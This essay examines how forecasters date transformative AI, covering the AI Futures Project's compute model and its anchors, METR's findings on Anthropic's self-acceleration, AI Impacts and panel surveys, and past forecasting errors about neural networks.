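The AI Futures Project simulates how effective compute grows, including AI's contribution to its own development. In the simulation, the automated coder arrives once effective compute reaches a certain level. The forecasters can't observe that level, so they infer it from something they can observe. The first version used METR's time horizon, and the August 2026 update added two alternatives, coding uplift and revenue.

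For the time-horizon anchor, the forecasters must decide how long a task an automated coder could complete. They admit that the right length is unclear and that perhaps no finite length is right. They must also decide whether the horizon will double faster over time. Nobody can yet check this assumption, and a small change in it moves the date a long way. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon grows from 12 hours to a working year in about 22 months and becomes infinite after 40 months. At a constant rate, it takes 30 months to reach a working year.

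Coding uplift, the anchor they weight most heavily, is how many times faster software engineers at an AI company work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they project the excess over 1. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, estimated in August that the uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

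The calculation is simple, but people disagree widely about the inputs. A METR experiment produced uplift estimates between 1.04 and 1.2, which are probably too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 moves the date to spring 2030. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another seven months later. That implies a doubling time of 2 months, or about 3.5 after a correction for an unusually strong model. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, 3.5 months gives November 2027. Part of the rise may come from a change in method, because the 1.25 is a median from 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool and the 4 is a different kind of average.

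The revenue anchor works in a similar way. The forecasters relate the revenue of the leading AI developer to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the score. They then guess how much the company would earn when it reached the automated coder milestone. Revenue is easy to observe and hard to fake, but it also depends on prices, competition and how much computation a company devotes to paying customers.

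All three anchors gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and most of those inputs are personal estimates. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, and Eli Lifland had seen the results of a simplified uplift model before he set his own values.

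They also adjust the results by hand. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80% because the model might be missing something. Lifland had made a similar adjustment to the result of the model behind *AI 2027*, moving the date for a superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone than the automated coder, from December 2028 to 2030. He now thinks his adjustment was right.

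### How the medians have moved

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. Both forecasters have since moved their dates later, and then earlier again.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | Superhuman coder | about 2027 when writing began | 2030 |
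| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | slightly earlier | slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project gave several reasons for the change in April. Newly tested models had kept to the faster trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had also reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also estimated that events were moving at about 65%, and later 75%, of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario.

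The November forecast is a bigger change than it appears in the table, because it is for a superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to build than an automated coder. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The median forecasts in large surveys of researchers are decades later.

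Most of this change came from one report. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the current acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

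The model runs many simulations of the future with different inputs. They responded by keeping only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later, because the speed-up grew more slowly in the runs that met both conditions. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

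Filtering out the runs that don't match the observed result makes sense if the model is sound and its inputs were wrong. But if the model gave that result a very low probability, its structure may be wrong too, and then the remaining runs are a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned of possible errors and could not firmly establish why the model had failed to predict the acceleration.

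The evidence from Anthropic is also hard to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and might exaggerate real improvement, and that growth before the acceleration may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. One person's productivity can rise much more than the company's, for example if finished code has to wait for computing power before anyone can test it.

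METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, AI's contribution is smaller than the AI Futures Project assumed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also asks why forecasters needed METR's report to believe what AI companies had been saying for months.

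### From the measured quantity to transformative AI

An automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher would be transformative, in Karnofsky's sense, only if it led to a change as large as the industrial revolution. Forecasters who extrapolate benchmarks therefore have to assume that systems with higher scores are also better at real work, and that this ability will transform society.

New data from inside AI companies bears on the first assumption. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks at Google that would take a person about 9 minutes. For OpenAI, he gets 16 minutes after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Converting a model's score on the capabilities index to METR's scale gives estimates 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one. Part of the gap is expected, because METR times skilled people who are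 new to the problem, and a specialist can sometimes do the same task up to ten times faster.

A fixed gap would only delay the forecast date. If horizons double every 4 months, a 33-fold gap takes 20 months to close. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend.

The time horizon at lower success rates has grown faster. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures. In March the company's agents completed 23% of tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours and 13% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours. By November the figures were 46% and 35%. The agents did better on the longer tasks in November than on tasks half as long in March, so the horizon at that level of success had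 more than doubled in about eight months. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to AI as it improved. The figures understate progress if staff assigned harder tasks, and overstate it if they learnt to avoid the AI's weak points.

The agents' success rate also varied by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. An average horizon doesn't show this variation, and a company can't dismiss its engineers while AI fails at an essential part of the job. Epoch AI found a similar difference between scores and usefulness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them had the highest scores on its capabilities index.

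Forecasters can update *N* and *g* whenever a new model appears, but they have no comparable way to update *T*. In April, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of 4 months, the cut alone brings the date forward by more than six months.

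## Why experts disagree about the date

Nobody can measure how capable AI must be to transform society, so researchers ask experts when they expect this to happen and combine the answers. AI Impacts has run the largest of these surveys. It published the latest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the dates respondents predicted in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a small poll by the publication Cybernews, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises AI company leaders' predictions.

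| Group | Asked in | Milestone | Answers | Median | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | HLMI | 1,714 | 2047 | Grace and colleagues |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | HLMI | up to 1,580 | 2042 | Portfolio |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | at least 264 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Forecasting Research Institute |
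| AI researchers polled by Cybernews | October 2026 | AGI | 103 | 2029–2031 | Playtech |
| Leaders of AI companies | by late 2025 | Human-level AI | a few people | range of 2026–2029 | Wladawsky-Berger |

Some of these groups are predicting different things. Cybernews counted a system as AGI if it does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. By that definition, 22% of its respondents said AGI already exists. Another 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five, so the median answer was three to five years. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's definition is much stricter, since it requires AI to outperform top professionals.

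The AI Impacts figure of 2042 also comes from answers that researchers gave 21 months before publication, when the leading models had much shorter time horizons.

### How wording changes the date

AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which it calls the full automation of labour. The forecast dates are much later than those for HLMI, which it defines by tasks instead of occupations.

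| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people should also be able to do every occupation. A 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 should therefore mean about a 50% chance of full automation by then. Yet researchers in the 2023 survey gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance only by 2116. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether they really expect AI to become better than people at everything, including AI research, and then leave the world largely unchanged for two generations.

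Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap, but they point to differences between the questions. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents predicted when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may think of obstacles they would miss when asked about "every task". Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that no major disaster would interrupt science. Some people may also think of a job as more than its tasks. A surgeon, for example, takes responsibility for the patient as well as operating.

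A third question in the survey asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Someone who has worked for ten years and thinks the area has covered a third of the distance would need another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, which is closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. But each researcher was projecting only one area, and HLMI would not arrive until the slowest area reached human level.

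The median therefore depends heavily on which survey question one quotes. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the two questions and recommends giving a range, with a 20% chance that AI can do all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Changes over time are more informative than any one date, because AI Impacts has kept the wording almost identical. Both dates moved earlier in each of the last two surveys, so researchers probably became more optimistic about the pace of AI.

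### Who is asked and who answers

AI Impacts sends its survey to everyone it can reach who published in the previous year at any of six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% took part in 2023. In the latest survey, 2,052 of 19,874 did, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

When only 15% of the people surveyed reply, a small difference between their views and everyone else's can move the median date by years. Suppose those who reply put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 50% on average, and the other 85% would have said 40%. The average for everyone would be 41.5%, and the median date would fall some years after 2047.

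Critics of surveys of AI researchers have mostly worried that people who fear AI are more likely to respond. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the 2023 survey leaned towards alarm, and a reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that respondents were paid to take part. Respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else, 5%. This is good evidence that worried researchers didn't produce the risk figure, but it doesn't show whether they skewed the forecast dates.

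The known biases could make the survey's dates too late or too early. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI earlier than others and were only 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher. Portfolio adds that the survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. If those employees expect faster progress, as their leaders do, a representative survey would give an earlier date. But Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

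AI researchers may not be the right people to ask, even if the sample is perfect. They know the technology, but few have practised forecasting. Company leaders see unreleased models, but they have investors to impress. Even so, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that they were only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters have proven records, but on other subjects. On the panel, their median date for AGI is just three years earlier than the experts', and both are about two decades later than the company leaders' dates.

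### The panel and its disputed question

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks the same people new questions every month, so it can show whether they have changed their minds. A change between two AI Impacts surveys, however, could partly come from a different mix of respondents.

In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both averages rose by less than half a level, but 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a level and 11% lowered theirs by more than a level.

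In spring 2026 the experts gave, on average, a 35% chance of level 9 or above by 2040, which is close to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Their answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance of it by 2039. The first figure is a mean and the second comes from medians, so the comparison is rough, but many panellists seem to think AI could transform society before it meets the panel's strict definition of AGI.

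The Forecasting Research Institute misreported the panel's best-known result. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would in 2030 pick each scenario as the best match for what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any software engineer and does years of research in days. The average expert answered 23% for this scenario, which the institute announced as the chance that it would happen.

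An expected share of votes is different from a probability. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 25% chance that AI advances so fast that 80% of the panel picks "rapid", and that otherwise only 4% will. Her expected share is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 4, or 23%. Another is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to read the descriptions generously and pick "rapid". Both would answer 23%, although the first sees a 25% chance of rapid progress and the second sees none.

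After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and its announcement to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The old wording had already spread, and Wladawsky-Berger repeats the figure as a 23% chance.

Critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes make coffee and load the dishwasher. Forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect such robots until mid-2032. A co-author of the report replied that panellists were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. This is a fair defence of the categories, but respondents who see only these options may still take the middle one as a sensible default.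 The panel's AGI forecast avoids the first problem because the institute asked directly for the probability that most panellists would agree.

### Do better scores mean useful work?

Experts also hold different beliefs about AI itself, so better surveys would not remove the disagreement. Eli Lifland, whose forecasts rely partly on benchmarks, expects that if AI keeps improving at long software tasks, it will soon automate most of the work of building AI, after some delay for skills the benchmarks miss. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argued in 2025 that full automation would probably take decades. He thinks jobs require abilities that benchmarks barely test, such as keeping a plan coherent for months.

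Evidence from work outside software gives Lifland's side some support. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks from an official American list of occupations. The raters were experienced in the jobs concerned. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI succeeded roughly 60% of the time in spring 2024 and more than 70% by autumn 2025. Progress was broad and gradual, as one would expect if general ability were improving. If it continues, AI will complete most such tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

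That forecast is for "minimally sufficient quality" on separate tasks, but a job combines many tasks. If a project has ten independent steps that must all succeed, and nobody corrects mistakes, an AI that succeeds at 88% of steps finishes 28% of projects, while one that succeeds at 97% finishes 74%. The steps in a real project are not independent and an AI can check its own work, but small differences in reliability could still determine whether an AI can replace a worker or only assist one.

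AI companies have gone further than most employers. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic estimates that AI at least collaborates on over 90% of its AI research and development. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. But effort is a poor measure of results, because a week that an agent spends on a failed idea still counts towards the total.

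Researchers could test these two views by giving each new model the same set of complete projects from ordinary companies and having clients decide whether to accept the work without knowing who did it. Lifland's approach would look right if acceptance rose in step with benchmark scores, while Erdil's would look right if acceptance barely moved as scores kept rising.

### Can AI speed up its own development?

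Many AI researchers take seriously the idea that AI could greatly accelerate its own progress. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median researcher gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a set of interviews, found agreement on the likely path, from tools that speed up programming to systems that run whole research projects alone. Participants disagreed widely about when this would happen and how fast.

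In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, superforecasters gave lower odds to a rapid acceleration in AI progress than specialists in AI forecasting did. The study asked how likely it was that progress over the next few years would triple in speed, fitting the advances of 2018 to 2024 into two years. The specialists gave a median of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. Estimates rose only to 18% on the assumption that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

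Their caution makes sense if research has parts that AI can't speed up. Suppose a share *w* of research time is spent waiting for experiments, and AI makes everything else *k* times faster. The overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*). If waiting takes a third of the time and AI does the rest ten times as fast, research goes 2.5 times as fast. With infinitely fast AI, it would go three times as fast, just enough to fit six years of research into two.

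Others reply that *w* need not stay fixed. A better researcher wastes fewer experiments, and AI might learn to predict which experiments will fail or to get the same answer from smaller ones. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how far skill can substitute for computing power.

METR's report on Anthropic is the strongest evidence so far that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but more spending on computing could explain part of what it found. A cleaner test would hold a company's computing power for experiments constant while it added AI researchers. If progress still sped up, skill would be replacing computing power; if not, the extra AI researchers would mostly be waiting for machines to run their experiments.

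### Can the current kind of model get there?

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models won't reach human-level intelligence. They learn mainly by predicting text, and he believes text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world. He wants researchers to build systems that learn how the world behaves and use that knowledge to plan. If he is right, forecasters can't date human-level AI by extending today's trends, because those trends describe the wrong kind of system.

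Scott Alexander argues the opposite in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten. He thinks AI already has enough raw intelligence for most office work, since it can answer questions in quantum physics. In his view, it falls short because it gets confused, makes things up, and doesn't understand its situation or act well on its own, but he thinks these faults are shrinking about as fast as time horizons are growing. He puts the chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also takes seriously two possible barriers. Models might need to keep learning on the job in a way that written notes can't replace, or progress might slow near the top of the human range, where there is less material to learn from.

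In the Cybernews poll, 52% of researchers said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19% said current methods are enough, and 26% said they might be. Yet 66% said AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. The 52% and the 66% must overlap by at least 18% of respondents, so some researchers who think current methods are not enough apparently expect the breakthrough soon.

LeCun's objection also matters more for HLMI than for an automated coder. HLMI includes physical work, so it would be delayed if AI had a poor grasp of the physical world. An automated coder works entirely with text, so it could arrive even if LeCun is right.

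One way to test the disagreement is to give a model an unfamiliar job for six months without retraining it. A good new employee makes fewer mistakes in the sixth month than in the first. If the model improved as much, using only its notes and earlier work, Alexander's suggested barrier would look weak, and so would one reason for thinking language models are a dead end. Both sides would first have to agree on what counts as a language model, because otherwise skeptics could credit any success to a new method.

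### How quickly will institutions use it?

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also estimates the delay between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the delay is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten. Adding ten years to his median of 2034 gives the mid-2040s, although adding medians isn't strictly valid.

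The case for slow adoption rests on precedent. Personal computers were invaluable for most jobs about 20 years before most jobs used them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to take decades too, because of obstacles such as regulation and liability.

AI might spread faster because most offices already have the computers it runs on, and because a capable system could help install itself by training staff and writing the software that connects it to a company's records. Alexander notes that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' revenue did at the same stage.

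The first occupations that AI can fully perform will provide evidence about how long adoption takes. Researchers could record when AI passes blind tests of complete work in, say, translation and medical diagnosis, and then measure how many years pass before it does half of that work. If AI reached that share within three years in translation but not in diagnosis, regulation and liability would be likely causes of the delay. If both took 15 years, the obstacle would probably be more general.

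Adoption shouldn't affect the AI Impacts dates, which are about feasibility. But if respondents considered adoption when thinking about whole occupations, that could help explain why they expect full automation so much later than HLMI.

### When averaging helps

Averaging forecasts works best when experts make different mistakes. If their errors are independent and equally large, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of experts, so the average of 100 forecasts has a tenth of one expert's typical error. But AI experts read the same papers and see the same models. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.5, the average of 100 still has about 71% of one expert's typical error, and adding thousands more experts would hardly reduce it.

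Averaging the experts' forecasts is still a sensible choice for someone who can't tell which expert is right. Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 20% and 80%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.04 and 0.64, an average of 0.34. The average forecast, 50%, scores 0.25. The average forecast's score is never worse than the average of the individual scores, though the better forecaster may still beat it.

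The Forecasting Research Institute found that uncertainty within individual experts and disagreement between them each account for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. For example, if each expert's forecast has a standard deviation of ten years, and the centres of those forecasts also have a standard deviation of ten years, the combined forecast has a standard deviation of √(100 + 100), or about 14 years, because variances add. Resolving every disagreement between the experts would reduce it only to ten years. A reader who relied on just one expert's forecast would be too confident.

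The panel's experts can disagree widely on individual questions. Wladawsky-Berger reports their forecasts of how likely AI is to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. The experts also forecast what share of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 will come from drugs AI discovered. A quarter said at least 50%, and another quarter said 10% or less.

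A median can hide a split among experts. Suppose five experts put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 5%, 10%, 15%, 80% and 90%. The median is 15%, which doesn't reflect how confident the last two are, and the mean is 40%, which none of them believes. AI Impacts averages its respondents' probability curves, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, so the two could publish different dates even if their experts gave identical answers.

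The split also affects how a forecast should change. Suppose half the experts give AGI by 2040 a 90% chance because they think benchmark gains carry over to real work, and the other half give it 10% because they think the gains don't. The average is 50%. Then companies start accepting complete projects from AI, which the optimists had given an 80% chance and the sceptics 20%. Someone who had trusted both camps equally should now give the optimists four times as much weight as the sceptics, which raises the forecast to 74%. If all the experts had said 50% for the same reasons, the same news might have moved the forecast much less. Surveyors would therefore help planners more if they published the full spread of answers and what each camp expects to see next.

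## What forecasters got wrong about neural networks

It is too early to check the dates that experts give for transformative AI, but many older and shorter-range forecasts about AI can now be checked against what happened. Forecasters greatly overestimated progress in some cases and greatly underestimated it in others, and some people made both errors.

### Early optimism and early doubts

The best-known early errors were overly optimistic forecasts. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics valued. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to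 about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

Muehlhauser (2016) found only one period, from 1956 to about 1973, when many leading AI researchers seem to have expected human-level AI within a few decades. He read histories of the field and tracked down the original predictions for Open Philanthropy, to check the common argument that AI has always been prone to hype and so today's forecasts are probably too optimistic as well.

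Later writers have exaggerated how optimistic early AI researchers were. Simon is famous for saying in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied having said it. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years and 32% said in 20 to 50 years, both too early, but 42% expected it to take more than 50 years.

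The AI boom of the 1980s was mainly in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. One of them checked orders for new computers and was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. In a collection of published forecasts, Muehlhauser found only three predictions of human-level AI that individuals made between 1971 and 1992. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn each other about inflated expectations.

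So the history contains one clear case of experts expecting human-level AI much too soon, which is weaker evidence of a habit than several would be. Muehlhauser also warned against drawing strong conclusions from the collected forecasts, because about 70% came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or people who answered one blogger's questions.

Meanwhile, many researchers came to expect too little of neural networks. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what simple networks can do. The standard example is a network with one layer of weights that has to respond only when exactly one of two inputs is on. It adds the weights of the active inputs, *a* and *b*, and responds if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. It must not respond when both inputs are off, so *t* can't be below zero. It must respond to each input alone, so *a* and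 *b* must each exceed *t*. Both weights are therefore positive, so *a* + *b* also exceeds *t*, and the network wrongly responds when both inputs are on.

A second layer of weights solves the problem, but researchers at the time had no widely known way to train one. According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser cites, funding for neural networks soon fell to almost nothing. The proofs were correct, but limits on the simplest networks were not a good reason to give up on neural networks altogether.

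Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more accurate about neural networks than most forecasters. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new kind of computer, in which no single component had a simple, easily described function. That description fits modern neural networks well. In 1963 he wrote that simulating nerve cells had a "long-range future" but would probably produce little that was spectacular within a decade or two. The simulated networks of the day had at most a few thousand cells.

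### Hinton and Hofstadter

Geoffrey Hinton, who did as much as anyone to revive neural networks, made the best-known recent overestimate of their effects. At a 2016 conference in Toronto, he said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that neither of the two other leading AI researchers on stage objected.

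Ten years later, America has about 10% more radiologists, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average salary was $571,000 in 2025. At the Mayo Clinic, the number of radiologists rose from about 260 to more than 400 while the department adopted over 250 AI models, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had been thinking only about image analysis. He thought he had been right about the direction of change but had expected it too soon.

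Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, which depended on much stronger assumptions. Even if AI had read every scan better than a person by 2021, hospitals would have needed fewer radiologists only if reading scans was most of the job, hospitals could use AI without a doctor, and demand for scans stayed about the same. But radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Radiologists' caseloads also rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI had made imaging cheaper and faster. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, they would have stopped receiving new radiologists in about 2022, during a shortage, because radiologists train for five or six years after medical school.

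Hinton made the opposite mistake about AI in general. When he left Google in May 2023, he told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He soon gave a new range of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind even more. He won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how minds arise from matter. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 podcast interview with Amy Jo Kim, he said he had expected computers to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near a human mind, and had never imagined that they would surpass people. Now part of him thought they would do so in 5 years, part thought 20, and part had no idea.

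Hofstadter used to assume that AI would take an enormous amount of time to achieve. He traced this view to learning to program in about 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program. He saw AI as the art of making very rigid systems behave fluidly. But neural networks learn from examples instead of following written rules, so they can often make sense of a misspelt question. His experience of ordinary programs was a poor guide to what networks would do.

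Hofstadter was also surprised that deep thinking could come from a network in which signals travel only forwards. Several readers of *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a post with excerpts from the interview, replied that a language model reads back what it has written before choosing each new word. Signals travel one way within each step, but the model's output becomes part of its next input. The post also says that Hofstadter had voiced similar worries in private since at least 2014, while his public criticism of early language models circulated widely. People who relied on his public statements would have thought him more confident than he was.

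### Forecasts that were too low

Hinton and Hofstadter gave opinions in talks and interviews. Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence, because participants state probabilities in advance and someone later checks every forecast, including the uninteresting ones.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the tournament's four stages and its incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that participants had given to AI achievements that later happened.

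| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but still not well. On the Olympiad question, both groups would have scored far better by forecasting 50%. The same few years of progress in language models produced all four results, so the four misses are not independent.

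Across all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts more so. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their better results on AI may be partly due to a general optimism about their own subjects.

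The typical participant also did worse than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, so expecting little change was usually a good rule. Superforecasters may have learnt this rule from years of questions about politics and economics, and it would have served them badly on AI benchmarks.

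Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, had already seen forecasters make this mistake. In August 2021 he paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, where 60 to 70 people predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of each June from 2022 to 2025. These were the results for the first year.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
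| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
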